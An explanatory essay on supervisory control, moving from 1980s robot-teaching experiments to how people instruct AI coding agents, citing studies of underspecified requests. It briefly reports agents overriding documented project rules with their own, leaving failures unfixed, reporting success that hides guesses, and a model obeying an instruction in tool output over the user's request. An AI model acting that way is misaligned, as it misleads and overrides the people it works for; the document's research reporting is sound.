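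Someone's mental model is hard to discover. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators often cannot describe their own knowledge, and that their actions may contradict what they say. They suggest asking an operator to predict how the system will respond to various actions, with a probability for each, and then comparing the predictions with the results. If a developer is 90 per cent sure of each of twenty predictions and only twelve come true, she understands the system less well than she thinks. The US Weather Service had collected such forecasts from its staff for some years and given the staff modest feedback on their accuracy.

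### What people learned from a black box

Frank Laritz, a master's student in Sheridan's group, ran the "black box" experiments. He gave five people a box with two inputs and two outputs. The box contained a network of eight resistors, four of which could fail. Participants set the inputs, selected a fault or no fault, and watched the outputs. They then wrote rules for telling which fault the box had.

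One participant's first rule was that if A is high, B is low and D is significantly greater than C, the box has fault 1. Participants also drew curves to show how well a word such as "high" fitted each value. A computer used these curves to apply the rules. Suppose that, for one set of readings, "A is high" is true to degree 0.9, "B is low" to 0.7 and "D is significantly greater than C" to 0.4. The computer takes the lowest of the three, so the rule is true to degree 0.4. It does the same for every rule and reports the fault with the highest result, if that result exceeds a threshold.

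Laritz tested each set of rules on thirteen cases. Five were conditions the participants had already seen: each of the four faults, and no fault. In another four, two resistors had failed together, and in the last four, one had failed only partly. The best participant's rules were right in all thirteen cases. The weakest participant's were right in six, or in ten or eleven when Laritz combined the results in other ways. The other three participants' scores were in between.

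Laritz then tried a more complex network himself, with eight possible faults. His rules correctly identified normal operation and each of the eight faults alone, but only 18 of the 28 pairs of faults and 4 of the 8 partial faults. Refining the rules helped little.

Rules that work for a simple system may therefore fail in a complex one, when faults combine in ways that people have not experienced. This is a serious limit for planners, who have to think about situations that haven't happened yet. The scoring was also generous, since naming either of two failed resistors counted as correct. Because a computer applied the rules, the scores measure what people could write down, and may not reflect how well they would diagnose a fault themselves.

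Laritz concluded that it was better to watch first, then write rules, and only then define words like "high". But only two of the five participants worked in this order, and they chose it themselves, so they may have been better at the task to begin with.

### Settling what is wanted

A supervisor who understands a process perfectly can still be unsure what she wants from it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a better display can clear up confusion about what is happening, but not about what to do when goals conflict. Their example is an operator who could either do a job by hand to keep up her skills or leave it to the more efficient automatic system. They think the organization should set an explicit policy for such cases and follow it when evaluating operators.

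Calculating the best compromise would require an objective function, a formula that turns every result into a single score. A computer could then find the plan with the highest score. Sheridan and Hennessy give three reasons why supervision falls short of this ideal: nobody fully understands the real process, different people want different things and can describe them only vaguely, and people cannot carry out a plan with unlimited speed and precision.

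One way to build the formula is to ask people to choose between lotteries. One lottery might offer a 70 per cent chance of one result and a 30 per cent chance of another, and the other an even chance of two quite different results. Sheridan thinks people find a rapid series of such questions very hard to answer, especially about situations far from anything they want. He calls many of these methods theoretically rigorous but "empirical disasters".

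Sheridan prefers satisficing, or settling for what is good enough on every aim, an idea he takes from March and Simon's 1958 book *Organizations*. The supervisor stops when she is satisfied that she cannot do much better. Sheridan describes a computer aid, devised by Wierzbicki and colleagues, that helps her find out what is possible while she decides what she wants. She names a result she would like, says which changes would be improvements, and gives a rough idea of how much each aim matters. The computer then finds the achievable result that best fits her request. She can change the request and try again as often as she likes.

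Suppose the shop's developer has five methods to choose from and wants to keep both the time offline and the risk of damaged orders low (all figures here are invented). She first asks for 20 minutes offline and a 1 per cent risk. She considers ten extra minutes as bad as one extra percentage point of risk, so each counts as one unit. A simple program can measure how many units each method misses each target by and take the larger miss as the method's score, with the lowest score being best. Small batches take 20 minutes too long, which is 2 units, and carry 1 percentage point too much risk, which is 1 unit, so their score is 2.

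| Method | Minutes offline | Risk of damaged orders | Score for 20 minutes and 1% | Score for 10 minutes and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enormous batch | 15 | 8% | 7 | 5 |
| Large batches | 25 | 4% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Small batches | 40 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Small batches, every order checked | 70 | 0.5% | 5 | 6 |
| Old export tool | 45 | 5% | 4 | 3.5 |

The program suggests small batches. The developer wonders what she could gain by accepting more risk, so she asks for 10 minutes offline and a 3 per cent risk, and the program suggests large batches. She learns that accepting 2 more percentage points of risk would cut the time offline by 15 minutes. Perhaps she decides that a night-time interruption matters less than she thought, and goes back to small batches.

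The program can reject the export tool without any information about her preferences, because large batches are both faster and safer. The other four methods form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no alternative beats any of them on one aim without being worse on the other. Choosing among them requires a judgment about what matters. In his 1988 paper, Sheridan suggests that this kind of choice may be "the ultimate reason" to keep human operators, even if engineers automate everything else.

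Sheridan's group developed the idea further. James Roseborough, a student, was building the vehicle-control version, in which the operator had to balance time, energy, and deviation from the ideal path and final position. In *Satisficing Decision-Making in Supervisory Control*, Charny and Sheridan describe GraMAD, a graphics program for choosing from a fixed list of options, and discuss experiments in which people used it. In 1988, Sheridan cited laboratory work by Charny showing that the way people entered their adjustments and saw the consequences was critical.

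An aid like this can compare only the options and aims that someone has given it. The table has no column for the accountant's report, so the program could recommend any of the five methods without warning that the report might fail. Fischhoff, a decision researcher who took part in the 1983 workshop on supervisory control, says that computers are well suited to handling more considerations than a person can keep in mind. But he adds that somebody must still define the problem and decide how to trade one objective against another.

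### Choosing a strategy

Once the supervisor knows what she wants, she needs a way to get it. She can also share this work with a computer. Sheridan's 1984 report describes early trials in which Charny gave people a grid of possible moves, each with a reward. The screen showed larger rewards as brighter points. People had to find the path with the largest total reward, and each move had to be next to the one before.

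People could not reliably spot the best path by eye, although Charny and Sheridan had hoped they would. Next, people picked a few points they thought the path should pass through, and the computer joined these points by always taking the step with the largest immediate reward. This did not work well either, because a step with a high reward can lead to steps with low ones. If one route offers rewards of 5 and then 1, and another offers 3 and then 8, the computer takes the first route and collects 6 instead of 11.

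The third arrangement worked much better. People again picked the intermediate points, but the computer used dynamic programming, a method that finds the best total over a whole stretch of the path. The person's choices also reduced computing time, because the computer could skip large parts of the grid. Sheridan reports no scores for these informal trials. He says the person's hunches had proved right in the cases checked so far. But he also expected that people reviewing the computer's choice might find that it had left out a constraint they had taken for granted.

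A developer and an AI agent can divide a database move in a similar way. She might decide to rehearse on a copy, move the orders at night, and keep the old database for a month, while the agent works out the steps in between. The rehearsal serves the same purpose as the planning simulators that Sheridan proposed for work in space, where an operator could try a manoeuvre on a computer model before using the real machine. But a rehearsal tests only what the copy contains. If the accountant's report isn't connected to the copy, the rehearsal won't show whether the move breaks it.

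A strategy also has to respect rules from outside the task. Sheridan's 1988 comparison of what the person and the computer each need to know makes the person responsible for knowing the laws, institutional policies and cultural norms that apply. For instance, the shop may be legally required to keep its sales records for several years. An agent can know a lot about such laws in general, but it may have no way of knowing what the shop has promised its accountant.

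### Who plans when the agent can plan too?

In the 1980s experiments, the computer searched within a problem that a person had laid out. A coding agent can itself propose the aims, the method and the test for success, and then follow its own plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest available study of how people and an agent divide this work, covering about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

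About 56 per cent of the sessions consisted mainly of writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents. Another 17 per cent were for operating software, 14 per cent for planning a change or exploring an existing system, and 13 per cent for analysing data or writing documents.

An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take, or what would count as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

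So people still make most of the planning decisions. But this count gives every decision equal weight. Keeping the old database and starting with the customer table could each count as one decision, although a mistake about the database would be far more serious. The category also combines aims with methods, so a user who sets every aim and leaves every choice of method to Claude could have the same 70 per cent share as one who shares both kinds of decision with Claude.

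Claude took more actions between messages when it made more of the decisions. Each user message led to about 10 actions on average. The average fell to about 8 when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. A user who leaves the planning to the agent therefore has fewer chances to correct it.

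### Does knowing the task matter more than knowing how to code?

Anthropic also had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked it to check, and which of them tended to correct the other. Because the rating applied to the task rather than the person's career, an experienced engineer could be a novice in an unfamiliar programming language, and an accountant who had never used Python could be an expert on the rules a Python script had to enforce.

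The strictest measure of success, "verified success", required both the model's judgment that the user had achieved her goal and at least one piece of hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or saved work. The looser measure also accepted partial success. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic adjusted the rates for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

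| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of those rated novice failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent at other levels.

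Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. On the looser measure, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer Claude comes more from knowing a subject well than from being able to write code.

The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the study suggests, partly because the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Most of the sessions were about code, and someone who knows a coding task well usually knows a lot about code. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is a user with deep knowledge of the program and its technical environment. Occupation also doesn't measure coding skill, since a scientist may have written programs for twenty years. The model was instructed not to treat coding as a sign of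 a software job, and it could infer an occupation in only about 70 per cent of sessions. People outside software who choose to use Claude Code may also be unusually comfortable with computers.

Another problem is that the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcript. A user who asks for the right tests looks more expert, and if those tests pass, they count as evidence of success, even though she may have done no better than someone who got the same program without asking for tests. Anthropic recognizes a similar problem with managers, who had the highest verified success of any large occupation but may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. This reliance on evidence in the transcript probably doesn't explain the whole gap between novices and the rest, because the gap is still about 14 percentage points on the looser measure, which depends less on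 hard evidence.

Experts got more work from each message than novices did, but much of the difference seems to come from what they were doing and which version of Claude they used. A typical message led to 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, or 140 per cent more. After Anthropic allowed for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the scale was associated with only 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert.

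Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that people without a coding background can use it successfully. It discloses the main limits. It could not see whether anyone used the finished code, it left out automated runs without a user present, and it relied throughout on a model's reading of the transcripts. Some of those readings agree with independent records. For example, over 90 per cent of the sessions that the model classed as creating or changing code did show code changes, but there is no independent record to check its readings of how much a user knew.

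An experiment could separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge by giving the same jobs to people who know the subject, people who can code, people with both kinds of knowledge and people with neither. The independent observations by Park and colleagues cannot separate them, because all 19 participants were experienced developers. In the shop's case, the accountant could have supplied the one fact missing from the developer's plan, but she might not have known that customers must not place orders while the agent is copying the last batch.

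## How were machines taught their tasks before they understood language?

Once a supervisor has a plan, she must put it into a form the machine can carry out. Before machines could follow instructions in ordinary language, she did this by moving the machine, giving it coded commands, or combining the two. These methods differ in how much she has to spell out and in how well the machine works when something has moved since she taught it.

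Suppose she wants a robot arm to put a steel peg into a hole in a metal plate. The peg is 10 mm wide and the hole 10.2 mm, so the peg goes in only if its centre is within 0.1 mm of the hole's centre. (These figures, and the others for the peg below, are invented.)

### Recording positions with a teach pendant

A teach pendant is a hand-held control box that an operator uses to move a robot arm and record its positions. To teach the arm to insert a peg into a hole, she presses buttons to move it until the gripper surrounds the peg, then presses another to store that position. She stores a second position with the peg directly above the hole and a third with the peg fully inserted. She also specifies the order of the positions, the speed, and when the gripper should open and close. The robot calculates how to move its joints from each stored position to the next.

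In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) call a task "absolute" if the robot always needs the same joint angles to do it. They compare this to driving a car, where the pedals are always in the same place relative to the seat. A robot doing an absolute task has to sense only its own joints. Most industrial robots worked this way in 1979, because a factory could make each part arrive in the same place every time.

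If someone moves the plate by a centimetre, the stored positions still lead to where the hole used to be, and the arm pushes the peg against solid metal. The robot cannot correct this, because the recording contains joint angles and no information about a hole. The operator has to record the positions again or clamp the plate in place.

### Leading the arm by hand

In lead-through teaching, the operator guides the robot's arm by hand through the whole movement while the robot records its joint angles at short intervals. The robot fills in only the small movements between samples. This suits jobs such as spray painting, where the whole path matters, not just the endpoint.

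An operator could do something similar with SUPERMAN, the experimental system Brooks and Sheridan built at MIT for underwater robot arms. She moved a "master" arm by hand, and a second arm copied it. The computer could record her movement every tenth of a second, so a five-second insertion would produce about 50 positions. She could also store single positions and choose whether the arm should stop at each one or pass through it.

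A continuous recording captures the operator's hesitations as well as her skill. As with the teach pendant, the robot repeats the old path exactly, even when the plate has moved.

### Writing a program

A robot language lets the supervisor write down conditions as well as movements. A program for the peg might look like this:

1. Move the peg to the stored position above the hole.
2. Lower it until something pushes back with a force of more than 5 newtons.
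3. If the peg has gone down 20 mm, open the gripper and finish.
4. Otherwise, lift the peg slightly, shift it to the next point in a search pattern, and return to step 2.

The person has to foresee what might happen and decide what the robot should do in each case. The robot measures the force and depth and chooses the matching branch.

One of SUPERMAN's programs screwed a bolt into a nut. The arm first turned the bolt once while the program checked the twisting force. Too much force meant that the threads had crossed. The arm then pulled on the bolt, and too little resistance meant that the threads had not engaged. If the bolt passed both checks, the arm kept turning it until it was tight.

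A search like the one in step 4 can correct small errors, but it becomes very slow for large ones. With 0.1 mm of clearance on each side, the robot needs about 157 tries to cover every place the hole could be if the plate has moved by up to a millimetre. If the plate has moved by up to a centimetre, the area is a hundred times larger, so the robot needs about 15,700 tries, which would take more than four hours at one second each.

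Programs also took a long time to write. *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) describes an assembly robot from 1973 that could pick the parts it needed out of a heap and put them together by feel. To teach it to assemble a new product, someone had to spend an hour showing it the parts and a day or two programming the assembly. The robot also needed carefully controlled lighting and backgrounds.

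### Commands relative to an object

The supervisor can avoid much of this work by describing positions relative to the plate instead of the robot's base. Brooks and Sheridan explain the difference with two ways of lighting a dark room. A person can find the switch by the door without looking because it is always in the same place. Someone may have moved the lamp on the table, so she has to find it first, but then she turns it on the same way as before.

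Suppose one corner of the plate is at (400, 200) when the operator teaches the task, meaning 400 mm along and 200 mm across from the robot's base, and the hole is at (450, 230). The hole's offset from the corner is (50, 30). If the plate slides 10 mm along, the corner moves to (410, 200), and the computer adds the same offset to find the hole at (460, 230). If the plate instead makes a quarter turn anticlockwise around its corner, the offset turns with it and becomes (−30, 50), so the hole is at (370, 250).

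SUPERMAN did this in three dimensions. The computer represented each position of the robot's hand as a matrix, a table of numbers that gives both the hand's location and the direction it faces. Let *S* be the first hand position that the operator taught, *P* a later one, and *N* the place where the hand starts this time. The new version of the later position is:

*N* × *S*⁻¹ × *P*

*S*⁻¹ × *P* gives the later position relative to the first, and this relative position stays the same wherever the object is. Multiplying by *N* moves it to the object's new place.

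The computer still needs *N*. In SUPERMAN, the operator supplied it by finding the object on a television picture, guiding the hand to it and pressing a button. The computer then did the rest of the task. Brooks and Sheridan chose this method because they considered computer vision complicated, unreliable and expensive, and expected it to remain unsuitable for such work for many years.

Any error she makes in placing the hand carries over to every later position. If she starts at the corner of the plate with the hand turned one degree off, the peg will miss a hole 58 mm away by about a millimetre. A relative command can deal with a plate that has moved a long way, but because of this error the robot may still need a short search at the end.

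The method also assumes that the plate stays still once the robot has started. Brooks and Sheridan worked out the mathematics for objects that keep moving relative to the robot, as happens when an underwater vehicle drifts in a current, but they had not yet tested it.

### Showing and saying

Sheridan divides commands into analogic and symbolic ones. With an analogic command, the operator's movement resembles the movement she wants from the machine, as when she pushes a joystick left to move a mechanical arm left. A symbolic command is a sign with an agreed meaning, such as a typed word or a button marked "grasp".

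SUPERMAN's program for removing a nut combined them. The operator first pressed a button to specify that the positions were relative. She placed the hand on the nut and pressed another button to record the position, set the gripping force with a dial, then turned the hand by 180 degrees and recorded that position too. With the remaining commands, she instructed the arm to pull gently and, if the nut resisted, to let go and repeat the turn until the nut came away.

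Describing the position of the hand on the nut in symbols would be awkward because it takes six numbers, three for where the hand is and three for how it is turned. A person who can see the nut can just put the hand there. But she cannot show the rule "if it resists, turn again" in one movement, because any one attempt follows only one of the two branches. She also needs a symbol to say which parts of her demonstration matter. A recording does not show whether she wants the robot to return to the same point in space or the same point on the nut.

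A second program dropped the nut in a box that never moved, so it used absolute positions. The operator could join the two programs and run them with one button.

Chu and colleagues also concluded that supervisors need both types of command. They recommended symbols for jobs fully specified in advance, and direct control for complicated movements that will not be repeated. In the system they built at Perceptronics, a company in California, the joysticks stayed active while the computer moved the arm. An operator who saw the gripper drifting to one side of a valve could nudge it back without stopping the automatic movement.

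### When did commands beat manual control?

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. Operators used switches that moved a remote arm at a set speed, a joystick that varied the speed, a master arm, or a master arm with force feedback, which let them feel the forces on the remote arm. They watched through one or two television cameras.

The participants were Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice; four trained operators, with about 20 hours in each kind of control; and two beginners, with three hours in total. Three people did each of the first four tasks in the table, and only Brooks did the last two. Each person repeated each task five times under each condition.

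| Task | What the operator did under supervisory control | Manual methods that were slower than supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Pressed a button | All except the master arm with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Pressed a button | All except the master arm with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Placed the hand on the nut | All except the master arm with force feedback |
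| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Grasped each block and chose a bucket | Switches and joystick |
| Open or close a valve | Placed the hand on the valve | All with one camera; only the harder methods with two |
| Dig with a shovel | Positioned the shovel | Switches and joystick |

Supervisory control was most useful when the operator had little to do before the computer took over, as with the tool rack, and when the task was hard to do manually. Beginners gained more from it than trained operators. It helped less with sorting blocks, because the operator still had to find and grasp every block herself, and a person with a master arm can do that quickly.

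In a shorter account of the same work, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan consider why the master arm with force feedback was slightly faster. Their computer needed time to convert positions and check its sensors, and it followed fairly rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went. In principle, a computer could be at least as fast as a person by copying the best human movement.

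Operators generally made fewer errors under supervisory control, including fewer collisions. But they also made a new kind of error when sorting blocks. They sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer carried the block to the wrong bucket. Someone moving an arm by hand can see it heading the wrong way and quickly correct it, but a machine given the wrong symbolic command may carry out the wrong action flawlessly.

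After the experiments, Brooks and Sheridan noticed another possible benefit of supervisory control. People had complained of boredom and fatigue during the manual trials and had taken breaks between them, but they had done the supervisory trials one after another without such complaints. Nobody had planned to measure this, so it is only a hint. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of a system in which the person and computer take turns, also reports shorter completion times and a preference for supervisory over manual control.

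The experiments included no time delay, although delay was one of the main reasons for wanting supervisory control under the sea. An underwater vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres. An operator controlling a vehicle at a depth of 3,200 metres would wait four seconds to see the result of each movement. Brooks and Sheridan cite earlier experiments on work in space, in which a delay could make tasks take at least four times as long. They reasonably expected delay to favour supervisory control but had not tested this.

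A more serious limitation is that Brooks and Sheridan did not include teaching in their times. They measured how long the operator took to locate the task and how long the computer took to carry it out, using programs that already existed. For the nut and the valve, they calculated the supervisory times by adding these two times instead of running the whole task. The results therefore show how useful a command is once someone has taught it, but not whether it was worth teaching. Sheridan and Verplank had suggested that, once a task was complex enough, supervisory control would still be faster with programming time included. The SUPERMAN results neither confirmed nor refuted this, partly because Brooks and Sheridan had no independent measure of complexity.

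### When was a command worth teaching?

A new command saves time overall only if it saves more time in use than it takes to teach. If the supervisor needs ten minutes to teach the peg task and saves 30 seconds on each peg, she breaks even after 20 pegs.

The Perceptronics experiments, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, come closer to measuring this. Operators gave commands by pressing keys from left to right, as if building a short sentence: "go to", "point", "8", "do". They could define up to ten points, ten paths and ten "chains", which were lists of commands that could include other chains. An example chain for closing a valve moved the arm along a stored path, then gave the operator control to line up the gripper. When she pressed "continue", the arm grasped the valve, turned it by running another chain twice, let go and returned the way it had come.

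Unlike SUPERMAN, this language had no loops or "if" commands. Chu and colleagues left them out to make the language easier to learn and remember, so the operator had to make most of the decisions that a SUPERMAN program could make by checking a force. They also kept commands short because they had found that people would probably go back to moving the arm directly if giving a command took too long.

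In experiments over several years, 6 to 12 paid participants did a simulated maintenance job on a structure of pipes and valves. In the first year, the aid that helped most let them tell the hand to move left, up or forward while the computer worked out the joint movements. They were significantly faster this way than when they controlled each joint separately. Storing points and sending the arm to them automatically did not make participants significantly faster, because they had to define extra points and the buttons for using the points were inefficient.

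In the second year, participants could define their own commands in the first trial and reuse them in the second. Defining commands slowed them down at first and saved some time later. Chu and colleagues claim in their opening summary that such commands can significantly reduce the time for repetitive tasks, but in their detailed analysis they found only a slight reduction in the overall job time, and it was not statistically significant. Results were better for turning valves, which took little time to teach and involved the same few steps each time. Chu and colleagues expected larger gains from repeating a procedure than from repeating an exact path through space, because paths usually take longer to define and need more help from the operator. By the second trial, participants had their commands ready and had practised using them, so the two advantages are hard to separate.

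The clearest gain came in the third year, when participants watched the arm on television and could build chains two or three levels deep. Chains cut the time to carry out the job by 51 per cent with a clear picture and 60 per cent with a poor one, compared with using only the built-in commands. A poor picture made the job 17 per cent slower with the built-in commands but had much less effect with chains, probably because the operator had less to do by eye.

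Total time, including the time spent defining the chains, fell by 18 per cent. If this figure applies to the clear picture, a job that took 100 minutes with built-in commands took about 82 with chains, of which 49 were spent carrying it out and 33 teaching. A second job of the same kind would take only 49 minutes. This was the first significant reduction in total time that Chu and colleagues had seen from letting the computer take over parts of the work. It is better evidence for teaching than the SUPERMAN times, which did not include teaching time.

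### Learning from demonstration

In all of these methods, a person decides in advance what the robot should store or which rule it should follow. In learning from demonstration, the person instead provides examples, and the machine works out a rule from them. The supervisor's function here is still teaching, because "learning" in the name refers to the machine.

To teach the peg task, she controls the arm herself and inserts the peg perhaps fifty times, with the plate in a slightly different place each time. A computer records the camera and joint sensor readings at each moment, along with the movement she makes. Engineers then train a neural network on these pairs, adjusting it until, given the sensor readings, it produces roughly the movement she made. When the robot works alone, it takes a new camera image many times a second, and the network outputs the next small movement.

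Unlike a robot taught by lead-through, which replays a recording, this one bases its movement on the image, so the movement changes if the plate shifts by a centimetre. The operator never has to define the hole or measure its position, but she has to show enough variety. If the plate was in the same place in all fifty demonstrations, the network may learn a fixed movement that fails when the plate moves, as a recorded one does.

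The operator's skill causes a subtler problem. She brings the peg down straight every time, so the demonstrations contain only straight pegs close to the correct path. If the network makes a small error and the peg touches the rim and tilts, the camera shows a situation that no demonstration included. The network's next movement is then more likely to be wrong and may tilt the peg more, which takes the robot even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

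A rough calculation shows how quickly errors can add up. Suppose the network makes one error in every thousand decisions in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers from an error. If an insertion takes 100 decisions, an average of 4.9 of them will be at or after the first error. If it takes 200, the average is 18.8, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the average. If the robot could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

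### Corrections while the robot works

Adding more flawless demonstrations does little to solve this, because they cover the same familiar situations. The robot needs examples of what to do after its own errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then tries the task. An expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. Engineers add these answers to the original examples, train the network again, and repeat the process. If the peg tilts in the first round, the second round of training includes examples of how to straighten it. As long as the expert can recover from such errors, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, instead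 of with its square.

These answers are hard to give while someone or something else controls the arm, because the person has to say exactly how far she would have moved the joystick, without seeing or feeling the result. In a common variation, she watches the robot, takes over when the peg begins to tilt, straightens it and gives control back. The computer records her correction for the next round of training. She monitors, intervenes and teaches within a few seconds, which is a very short version of the intermediate loop from intervening back to teaching. The method depends on how well she monitors, because an error she does not notice produces no correction.

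Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions a machine makes. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to produce a short sequence of movements at a time instead of one. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, a pair of inexpensive robot arms learned to do delicate jobs, such as slotting a battery into place, and succeeded in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little teaching, but one failure in every five or ten attempts would be far too many for a factory fitting thousands of batteries.

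More recent systems combine demonstrations and corrections with practice. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a robot model that learned from demonstrations, from people taking over when it made mistakes, and from its own attempts. The company reported that practice and corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. Many such models also accept a short instruction in ordinary language along with the camera image, so a supervisor can demonstrate how to do a task and then request it in words.

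## What changes when the instruction is written in ordinary language?

Operators at Perceptronics had to build commands from keys such as "go to", "point" and "8". A developer can now type "move the service to the new database", and an AI agent will start work. She doesn't need to learn a command language or record positions, but she loses a safeguard. A robot cannot run a program that refers to a position nobody has stored, so the operator learns of the gap at once. An agent that lacks a detail often guesses and carries on, so the developer may not find out until something breaks.

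The older systems could also fail without an obvious sign, as when a SUPERMAN operator pressed the wrong button. But the operator had given that command herself, whereas a developer may never have thought about the question her agent answered for her.

### From a sentence to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around the model turns some of that text into actions:

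1. The developer types her request.
2. The program combines it with other text, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, descriptions of the available tools, and rules stored with the project. Together, these make up the model's working context.
3. The model processes the context and writes a next step, such as a request to list the project's files.
4. The program carries out that step with a tool and adds the result to the context.
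5. The model processes the longer context and writes another step. This continues until the model writes a final answer instead of asking for a tool.

The tools can be simple. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents eight tools. Four were for listing, reading, writing and editing files, and the others let an agent replay a recorded case, run an experiment, question the user and submit its work.

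The developer's sentence is therefore only part of what the model works from, and other parts may contradict it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put a different instruction in each of five places: the company's policy, the project's configuration, the user's message, a tool's output and a note saved from an earlier session. In one trial, each instruction specified a different naming style for data fields, such as "camelCase" or "snake_case". Qwen3-8B, a small open model, called the tool again and used the style specified in the tool's output, not the one the user had requested.

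The rest of the context can also fill gaps in the request. For instance, if the agent opens a log of connections to the old database, it may find the accountant's user account there.

### What a short request leaves open

People leave things out whenever they speak or write, and a colleague usually fills in the rest. "Move the service to the new database" leaves at least seven questions open.

| Open question | A guess the agent might make | Possible result |
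|---|---|---|
| Which orders should move? | Only recent ones | The shop loses old sales records |
| When can the shop be offline? | Now, for as long as necessary | Customers cannot buy anything during the day |
| What should happen to new orders during the move? | The shop can stay open | The latest orders reach only the old database |
| What should happen to the old database? | Nobody needs it any more | The shop has nothing to go back to |
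| Who else uses the old database? | Nobody | The accountant's report fails |
| What if time runs out? | Keep going | The shop is still offline in the morning |
| What counts as finished? | The website loads | Nobody notices that some orders are missing |

A good agent would probably get several of these right. The difficulty for the developer is that a message reporting success may not reveal which questions the agent answered by guessing. She could write this instead:

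- Goal: Copy every order from the old database to the new one, then connect the website to the new database.
- Limits: Rehearse on the copy of the data first. Make the real move tonight, in small batches. Take the shop offline at 23:00 and have it open again by midnight. If you are still copying at 23:45, reconnect the old database and stop.
- Forbidden actions: Do not change or delete anything in the old database.
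- Test of completion: The website passes all its automatic tests, and every order is identical in both databases.
- Before the rehearsal: List every account that has read from the old database in the past three months, and ask me about any that this plan does not cover.

The developer can write the last line without knowing that the accountant exists. That line makes the agent look for something the developer may have missed, and three months is long enough to include a monthly report.

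### How good are the guesses?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well language models fill gaps in their instructions. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They gave the models instructions that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for a job, then checked the results against all 20. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time.

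The models were best at guessing format requirements, such as putting a summary first, and reached that standard in 70.7 per cent of cases. They reached it in 22.9 per cent of cases when the requirement applied only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The accountant's monthly report also applies only in certain circumstances.

A model's guesses can also change when the company updates it. After an update, performance on about 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An instruction may therefore stop working even though the developer has not changed it. Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and their main tests involved writing text rather than using tools.

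Liu and colleagues tested newer models on harder gaps. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the records, most of the timed-out payments had gone through, and only the reply was missing. An agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge those customers twice.

The 64 software and research tasks each had five requirements. The short instruction covered none of the five in 39 per cent of tasks and never more than two. The simulated user did not know the rest, but the agent could work them out from the project's files and records or by running experiments. Eight leading models completed 61 to 83 per cent of the tasks when the instruction included all five requirements. With the short instruction, they completed 3 to 28 per cent at the first attempt. After each failure, the user described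 the consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and by the fourth attempt the completion rate had risen to between 23 and 63 per cent.

The fall is so large partly because every task contained several gaps by design, but gaps are also common in ordinary work. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of first instructions left out something the job turned out to need. An agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest had to come from the users.

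Agents often failed even when they had the necessary evidence. In 25 of 100 failed runs, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, a test run showed the problem but the agent never fixed it. Making the agent write a plan first did not help. Of the three models tested this way, one succeeded as often as before and two succeeded slightly less often.

Supplying the requirements bit by bit also causes problems. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with an incomplete request, inspects the work and gradually reveals what else she wants. The strongest models succeeded about half as often as they did on the original tasks. As the feedback accumulated, they introduced bugs and dropped earlier requirements.

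### When should an agent ask?

An agent can ask a question instead of guessing, so the supervisor can teach it what she left out. Asking helps only if she knows the answer. It would help if a developer knew about the accountant but forgot to mention her. If the developer had never heard of the accountant, the agent would have to find her in the records.

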